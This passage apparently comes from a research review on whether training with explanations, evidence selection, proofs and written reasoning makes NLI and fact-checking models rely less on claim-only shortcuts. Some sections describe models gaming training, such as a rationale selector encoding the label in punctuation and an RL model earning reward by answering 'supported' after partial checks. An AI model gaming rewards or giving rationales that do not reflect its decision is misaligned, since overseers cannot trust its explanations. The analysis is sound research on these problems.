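Explanations lowered accuracy when the correlation was 0.2 or 0.6 and helped only at 0.8 or more. SNLI's natural cues seem to fall in the range where explanations don't help. A hypothesis-only model with 70% accuracy on three equally common labels has a correlation with the label of about (0.70 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.55, on a similar scale. This figure combines all the cues in the hypothesis, and a single word is a much weaker cue. The comparison is rough, since a model may learn one clear cue more easily than many weak ones, but it suggests GPT-3 would have gained little from explanations on ordinary SNLI data.

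The two studies disagree about data size as well. More data made explanations less useful for Ross and colleagues and more useful for Ludan and colleagues. The kind of cue may explain this too. A larger sample of SNLI contains more exceptions to its natural cues, such as entailed hypotheses with "not", so a model can learn from labels alone that these cues are unreliable. BART-base's gap between easy and hard pairs fell from 25 to 9 points this way. A perfect cue has no exceptions however large the sample is, so only the explanation tells the model that something else matters. With four times as much data and a perfect cue, GPT-3's accuracy fell slightly with labels only but rose by 8 points with explanations. (The larger runs also used a different learning rate and fewer passes through the data.)

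Both studies varied model size and found that larger models tend to benefit more from explanations. Size cannot be the only factor, since BART-large also benefited with only 400 million parameters. Size may also matter for different reasons in the two designs. A model that writes its explanation first has to write a good one before it can answer, which is hard for a small model.

### Whether the order matters

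Neither study varied whether the label or the explanation came first. Their results for BART-base and T5-base happen to allow a comparison, because both studies trained these models on 1,000 e-SNLI examples. Explanations hardly changed ordinary accuracy when the label came first, but when the explanation came first, accuracy fell by 39 points for BART-base and 31 for T5-base.

The order is a plausible cause, since an error in the explanation can carry over to the label, but the training also differed. Ludan and colleagues made four passes through the data with a fixed learning rate, while Ross and colleagues tuned the rate, allowed up to 50 passes and included the label-only copies. Ross and colleagues also used a version of T5 that had not been trained on SNLI; they say the standard version had.

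Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared the two orders directly. They had a larger model write rationales for three commonsense datasets, then trained GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B with the same rationales placed either before or after the label. Compared with training on labels only, rationales before the label raised accuracy by 5.0 points on average, and rationales after it by 8.3. Placing the rationale after the label was better in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

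They also scrambled the words within each rationale. Accuracy barely changed when the scrambled text came after the label, but when it came before, GPT-2's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 67.2% to 34.6%, far below the 63.1% it had reached with labels only. This drop fits the collapse of BART-base and T5-base, because a model that must write its explanation first depends on that text when it answers. The results also don't contradict the harm from mismatched explanations, since a scrambled rationale still contains words relevant to its own question.

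*Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem in a 2-billion-parameter video model trained on 900 examples. Accuracy fell when the rationale came first, partly because the model favoured the last answer option. It rose strongly when the answer came first. All these results concern ordinary accuracy, though, and an order that lowers a model's overall accuracy could still make it rely less on a shortcut.

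Kumar and Talukdar's objection, that a model can settle on its label before it writes the explanation, applies here too. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) tests this in a medical model trained on written reasoning by measuring the probability the model gives its eventual answer before it writes anything. The average was 0.64, down from 0.75 before that training. With four options, an even split would give 0.25. Much of the decision therefore comes before the reasoning, where a shortcut could influence it, though the study rules out the simple view that the model only justifies an answer it has already picked.

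### Bearing on claim-only bias

Ludan and colleagues planted cues that are not features of the claim alone. Length and clustering depend on the whole input. The first noun and verb are probably in the premise most of the time, because the e-SNLI prompt puts the premise first. In another test, the cue was a word such as "woman" or "girl" in the premise, and explanations raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6%. A model that follows this cue is using the evidence, though for a bad reason. A hypothesis-only model couldn't learn the cue directly.

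CREAK supplies no evidence with its claims. One claim is that the crack in the Liberty Bell sets it apart from other famous bells, and the explanation is that the bell is famous for its large crack. A model has to recall that fact, so better results on CREAK don't show that explanations make a model read evidence more carefully.

The hypothesis-only subset is therefore the only direct test, and the largest gain on it was 1.9 points. But its pairs include more doubtful labels than the rest of SNLI, a single classifier selected them, and the test covers only models that write the label first.

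In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger follow-up in which models also gave the label before the explanation. They trained 704 versions of T5-large and OLMo-7B on e-SNLI or FEVER claims with explanations by GPT-3, then tested them on 19 other datasets, including HANS and VitaminC. Models that predicted labels more accurately also tended to write better explanations. However, they didn't compare these models with ones trained only on labels, so the results can't show what training on explanations contributed. More data didn't always help here either. People rated OLMo's explanations 0.64 out of 1 when the model was trained on 128 e-SNLI examples per label, but 0.41 when it was trained on the full dataset.

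Nobody seems to have compared the two orders on the hypothesis-only subset, though the training data would be easy to build. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) already does something similar for images, placing the same rationale before the answer in one copy of each example and after it in another. For SNLI, one could train separate models on labels only, labels followed by explanations, and explanations followed by labels. A cue planted only in the hypothesis, like the tokens Clark and colleagues added to MultiNLI, would also let researchers vary the strength of the bias.

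## Highlighted evidence, proofs and reasoning traces as training signals

The e-SNLI experiments showed that a model can write a correct free-text explanation without using it to choose the label. Other methods try to tie the label more closely to the evidence by training a model to attend to particular words, select evidence before it answers, build a proof, or reason through the evidence in writing. Most tests of these methods measure accuracy or resistance to distracting text. A model could improve on both while relying on the claim's wording as much as before.

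### Attention to the words in an explanation

BERT predicts the label from a special summary token, which gathers information from all the words in the input. Attention weights, which add up to 1, set how much the token takes from each word. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT to put this attention on words that people had used or highlighted in e-SNLI's explanations, without requiring the model to write anything.

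Let eᵢ be 1 if word i of the sentence pair belongs to the explanation and 0 otherwise. The target weight dᵢ is eᵢ divided by the number of such words, and the training loss is

L = L_label + (λ/H) × Σ over h and i of (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

where aₕᵢ is the weight that attention head h gives to word i. BERT has several heads in each layer, each with its own weights, and Stacey and colleagues got the best results by supervising three heads in the last layer (H = 3) with λ = 1.

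One of their examples has the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The explanation is that a dog can't be sleeping while he swims. It shares "dog" with both sentences, "swims" with the premise and "sleeping" with the hypothesis, so each of these four words has a target attention weight of 0.25. A head that puts 0.7 on "sleeping" and 0.1 on each of the others has a squared error of 0.45² + 3 × 0.15², or 0.27. The loss therefore penalises a head for concentrating on "sleeping", the word from which the label can be guessed.

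| BERT, accuracy (%) | SNLI test set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.77 | 79.36 |
| Attention trained on explanations | 90.17 | 80.15 |
| Attention trained on shuffled targets | 89.50 | 78.84 |
| LIREx, which generates explanations | 90.79 | 79.39 |

The gain on the hard subset, which is directly relevant to claim-only reliance, is 0.79 points, averaged over 25 training runs. Shuffling the targets within each sentence lowered accuracy, so the choice of words matters and the extra loss alone doesn't help.

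Stacey and colleagues conclude that explanations help most on the hardest examples, which is true of the gain in percentage points but not of the proportion of errors removed. If the hard subset is a third of the test set, accuracy on the rest rose from about 95.0% to 95.2%, and errors fell by about 4% in both parts. BERT seems to have become slightly better at the task overall, with no clear shift from relying on the hypothesis to using the premise. In an earlier study, product of experts, which targets the bias directly, raised BERT's score on the hard subset by 1.7 points.

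LIREx, an earlier system that Stacey and colleagues adapted for comparison, improved most on the full test set but hardly at all on the hard subset, so nearly all of its gain must have come from pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right. Higher accuracy from explanations is therefore not evidence that a model uses the premise more.

The trained model paid more attention to words in the premise and less to punctuation and other uninformative words, but attention is only indirect evidence of what determines the label. For neutral pairs, targets based on e-SNLI's highlights draw attention away from the premise, because those highlights are all in the hypothesis.

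### Selecting evidence before answering

In a stricter design, one network selects words or sentences from the input, and a second predicts the label from that selection alone. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested whether this protects a model from misleading additions. They inserted a sentence into the evidence that resembled the claim but left the correct label unchanged. For the FEVER claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the passage mentions her marriage to Marc Anthony, and the added sentence is "Jason Bourne was unmarried."

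Under the strongest attack, models that select evidence first often lost less than 10% in performance, while models that read everything lost 11% to 27%. The protection depended on where the attack sentence appeared and how it was worded. Accuracy drops were 4 to 10 points larger when the selector was trained on evidence that people had marked.

These results don't show whether the models rely on the claim alone. The attack changes the evidence but leaves the claim and label unchanged, so a model that ignored the evidence would lose no accuracy. Selecting evidence doesn't block this shortcut either, because the second network needs the claim to judge it and can predict the label from the claim's wording, whatever evidence the selector passes on.

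*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports that an attack can change the text a model selects without changing its prediction. The tests covered FEVER and two sets of reviews. In such cases, the selected text may not have determined the prediction. On FEVER, the verdict may have stayed the same because the model relied on the claim's wording, though another relevant sentence could also support the same verdict.

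The VitaminC dataset, introduced in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021), can be used to find the important words without asking annotators to highlight them. It pairs nearly identical evidence sentences, so the words that differ, such as the sales figures in a pair about Westlife, must account for the change of label.

Highlighting such contrasts wouldn't force a model to use them. The correct highlight is the sales figure whether it supports or refutes the claim, so a model could learn to highlight it but base its verdict on something else. Measuring what the highlights add would require training on the same pairs with and without them.

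### Selections that reveal the label

The selected words can also become a shortcut themselves. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show how this can happen even in a dataset without artefacts. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and each contains a full stop and a comma, so neither mark predicts the label. But the selector reads the whole review, and it might choose the full stop in 90 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones, and the comma in the rest. A selected full stop then predicts a positive label correctly 90% of the time.

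The second network can learn this code, and because both networks train together to predict the label, training rewards the selector for using it. The model can then predict accurately while highlighting a punctuation mark as its "reason". Liu and colleagues found a real case in which the selector highlighted only a full stop in a positive beer review.

They also trained a network on random snippets that made up 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, but a network trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same snippets, so they contained little real information about the label. However, the first network did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorised its training snippets. In a more convincing test, they trained an attacker to select text from a review that would make the full-review network predict the opposite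 label, and it often succeeded. After they trained the network to treat such selections as uninformative, the attacker's success rate fell to about 50%.

This experiment used reviews, but the same problem could occur in fact-checking. The selector could send the second network the first evidence sentence when the claim contains "did not" and the last one when it doesn't. The second network could then infer the verdict from the sentence's position or style. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal that the claim had determined the verdict, and the highlighted sentence would look like evidence.

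### Proofs that determine the verdict

In a proof-based system, a fixed rule derives the verdict from a series of small comparisons between the claim and the evidence. *ProoFVer* (2021) does this with natural logic, which compares pieces of ordinary text instead of translating them into formulas. A language model matches phrases in the claim with phrases in the evidence and labels how each pair is related.

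Here is a simplified proof for the claim "Trevor Griffiths was not born in 1936", given evidence that he was born on April 4, 1935:

| Evidence | Claim | Relation | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trevor Griffiths | Trevor Griffiths | same meaning | supported |
| born on April 4, 1935 | born in 1936 | cannot both be true | refuted |
| (nothing) | not | negation | supported |

The verdict starts as "supported" and stays so while each phrase in the claim means the same as the evidence or something more general, such as "1935" for the full date. An incompatible phrase changes it to "refuted", and the negation then changes it back to "supported". If the claim added a birthplace that the evidence didn't mention, the verdict would become "not enough info".

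Training on proofs could make FEVER's give-away phrases, such as "did not", less useful as shortcuts, because a negation in a proof only reverses the result of the other comparisons. A model that handled "not" correctly would still have to compare details such as dates with the evidence.

*ProoFVer* describes its proofs as "faithful explanations by construction". This is true of the final step, because the proof determines the verdict. But a trained model predicts the relations in the proof, with the whole claim as input. If the claim's wording biases the model towards "refuted", it could predict a relation that leads to that verdict. Kumar and Talukdar suspected that a model's label similarly influences the form of its free-text explanation.

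The paper reports the best label accuracy on the FEVER leaderboard at the time, and better handling of superfluous evidence and counterfactual examples. The leaderboard result doesn't show whether the model relies on the claim alone, because that shortcut also works on FEVER's ordinary claims. The counterfactual result is more relevant, since a model has to follow the altered facts to do well on those examples.

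The symmetric test set better isolates reliance on the claim alone. But measuring what the proof itself adds would require comparing a proof-based system with a similar model that gives its verdict directly. The same comparison would be needed for QA-NatVer, a later system by Aly and colleagues in which a model chooses each relation by answering questions about the matched phrases.

### Explanations in the prompt

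Explanations can also guide a model without further training. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave five language models eight solved examples in the prompt, with or without explanations. When the examples had explanations, the models also wrote one for the new pair. People wrote some of the explanations in the examples, and GPT-3.5 wrote others after seeing a few human-written ones.

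The study used seven difficult inference test sets. Two of them, PICD and PISP, target partial-input shortcuts. The table gives the change in accuracy when the prompt included GPT-3.5's explanations:

| Change in accuracy (points) | SNLI | PICD | PISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +2.0 | +1.0 | +24.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | +7.1 | +5.2 | +17.2 |
| Vicuna 30B | −0.2 | −5.5 | +15.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | +4.9 | +3.0 | +7.3 |
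| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +3.6 | +12.9 | +24.3 |

Explanations improved every model's accuracy more on PISP than on ordinary SNLI, as would be expected if they made the models rely less on the hypothesis. On PICD, only GPT-3.5 improved more than it did on SNLI. Mistral's accuracy on PISP without explanations was 23.0%, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels, so some of its improvement may come from using the labels differently rather than from reading the premise more carefully.

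Human-written explanations lowered accuracy on PICD for four of the five models and raised it only for GPT-3.5, from 64.0% to 72.7%. He et al. noticed that prompts with these explanations often led a model to repeat the two sentences instead of explaining how they were related.

The researchers also shuffled GPT-3.5's explanations so that they no longer matched the examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5's accuracy then fell well below its score without explanations, so the content of the explanations matters. But the researchers never gave a model a different premise, so the study can't show directly how much the answers depended on the evidence.

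### Written reasoning before a verdict

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 3 to write a short line of reasoning and then say whether a document supports a claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasoning for the training data. Rao and colleagues kept only the 24,100 examples in which GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched the official label.

The metric was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on all other claims, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. LLMAggreFact combines nine fact-checking datasets.

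| Balanced accuracy (%) | Parameters | Writes reasoning | LLMAggreFact | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before training | 1 billion | no | 55.7 | – |
| Gemma 3 trained on verdicts only | 1 billion | no | 57.5 | 21.7 |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | yes | 78.1 | 64.7 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | no | 70.4 | – |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | no | 77.4 | 50.0 |

Rao and colleagues attribute the 20.6-point difference on LLMAggreFact to reasoning, but the verdict-only model is a weak baseline. Training on thousands of examples barely improved it, and AlignScore does much better with about a third of the parameters and no written reasoning. The verdict-only model also scored only 21.7% on SciFact, where a model that always answered "supported" would get 50%. It may have had a problem with its training or output format, which would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

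The main experiments include no claim-only model and no test with swapped documents, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that ThinknCheck uses the evidence more.

Rao and colleagues also trained a version of the model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for the correct verdict and the required format. This version tended to answer "supported" whenever the claim reused phrases from the document, even though it had to write out its reasoning first. A claim-only test would miss this shortcut, because the model needs the document to find the shared phrases.

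ThinknCheck did poorly on GSMClaims, a set of 2,634 claims based on school mathematics problems. Each problem becomes a document with two claims, one giving the correct result and the other a plausible wrong one. ThinknCheck was right 52.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its reasoning was evidently not enough to tell the two results apart, although the document contained everything needed to calculate the answer. Adding mathematical and scientific examples to the training data raised the score to 61.0%.

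In *ThinknCheck*, the teacher model had to reach the correct verdict by itself. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, instead told GPT-4o the correct label and asked for reasoning that led to it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this reasoning. They then had the model write reasoning for every possible label and trained it to prefer the reasoning for the correct label. Its average accuracy on the main test sets rose from 70.9% to 82.1%.

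The preference training is meant to discourage forced arguments for wrong labels. But if a claim's wording predicts its label, the model can also use that wording to predict which argument the training will favour. It could then learn to pick a verdict from the wording and write a fluent argument for it.

### Judging each document before answering

In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied question answering from several retrieved documents that may disagree or contain no answer. They trained four language models on 862 examples to judge each document, describe any conflict between the documents, and then either answer or refuse.

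Refusals improved most clearly, with F1 scores of at most 0.429 before training and at least 0.826 afterwards. Mishra and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same examples without the written judgements. With a 40-word prompt, those models did worse on every measure, so the gains don't come only from extra practice at answering and refusing.

The models mainly became better at deciding when not to answer. They did not consistently get better at finding the right answer. The share of responses that adopted the correct answer rose in 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, about what one would expect by chance.

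Even this improvement could come from a shortcut. All 128 test questions that call for a refusal come from a resource called Trust-Align, while the 608 answerable ones come from elsewhere. The training data also includes refusal examples from Trust-Align. A model that learned to recognise the style of those questions or documents could refuse correctly without checking whether the documents contain an answer. A question-only model would show how much the questions alone reveal, but Mishra and colleagues don't report one in their main results. Swapping documents between questions would be another useful check.

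They did run one experiment on the reasoning itself, in which they gave the models the correct judgement of every document. This improved how well the answers matched and cited the documents, but changed the average accuracy of the decision to answer or refuse by at most 0.4 points. The small change suggests that this decision did not depend heavily on the document judgements, but the trained models already made the right decision at least 92.7% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

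### Rewards for the evidence as well as the verdict

Reinforcement learning can make the reward for a verdict depend on finding the evidence. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models to search for evidence, reason about it and give a verdict together with a list of the sentences used. The reward is

R = R_label × w + R_evidence + R_format

R_label is 2 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and R_format is 1 if the output follows the required format. R_evidence is the number of correct sentences in the model's list divided by the number of sentences that are in either the model's list or the official one. The weight w is 1 if the model lists all the official evidence, 0.5 if it lists more than half and 0 otherwise. For a claim with three official evidence sentences, the possible rewards include these:

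| Output | Verdict reward after weighting | Evidence reward | Format reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, all three sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Correct verdict, two of the three and an irrelevant one | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Correct verdict, none of the three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict, all three sentences | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A correct guess without evidence therefore earns less than a wrong verdict with all the evidence. Without the weight w, one of the models began to list all the official evidence less often after about 60 training steps. The researchers think this shows that the model had learned a shortcut, such as answering "supported" after checking only part of a claim.

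The weight doesn't apply to claims labelled "not enough info", because they often have no complete set of evidence. A model can earn the full verdict reward on these claims without finding any evidence, so it can still learn to predict this label from the claim alone.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Dataset | Correct verdict (%): before | After | Correct verdict and evidence (%): before | After |
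|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 62.8 | 69.6 | 19.0 | 49.1 |
| FEVEROUS | 49.6 | 61.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| EX-FEVER | 42.7 | 61.1 | 17.6 | 31.7 |
| SciFact | 54.4 | 63.4 | 22.8 | 38.8 |
| HoVer | 62.3 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 53.7 |

On FEVER, the share of answers with both parts correct rose by 30 points, mostly because the model found the right evidence for supported and refuted claims. On SciFact, more than half of the gain came from claims labelled "not enough info", where the score rose from 63.7% to 90.3%. For supported claims, it rose only from 2.1% to 11.4%. Neither the scoring nor the reward requires complete evidence for "not enough info", which makes much of the SciFact gain a poor measure of how the model uses evidence.

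Veri-R1 clearly taught the model to find and list evidence more accurately. It is less certain that the verdict depends on that evidence, and the main experiments include no claim-only control. A model could predict from a claim's wording that the claim is false, then find and list the relevant sentences, and it would receive the full reward whenever the prediction was right. One could test for this by having the search engine return a sentence edited to reverse the correct verdict and checking whether the model's verdict changes.
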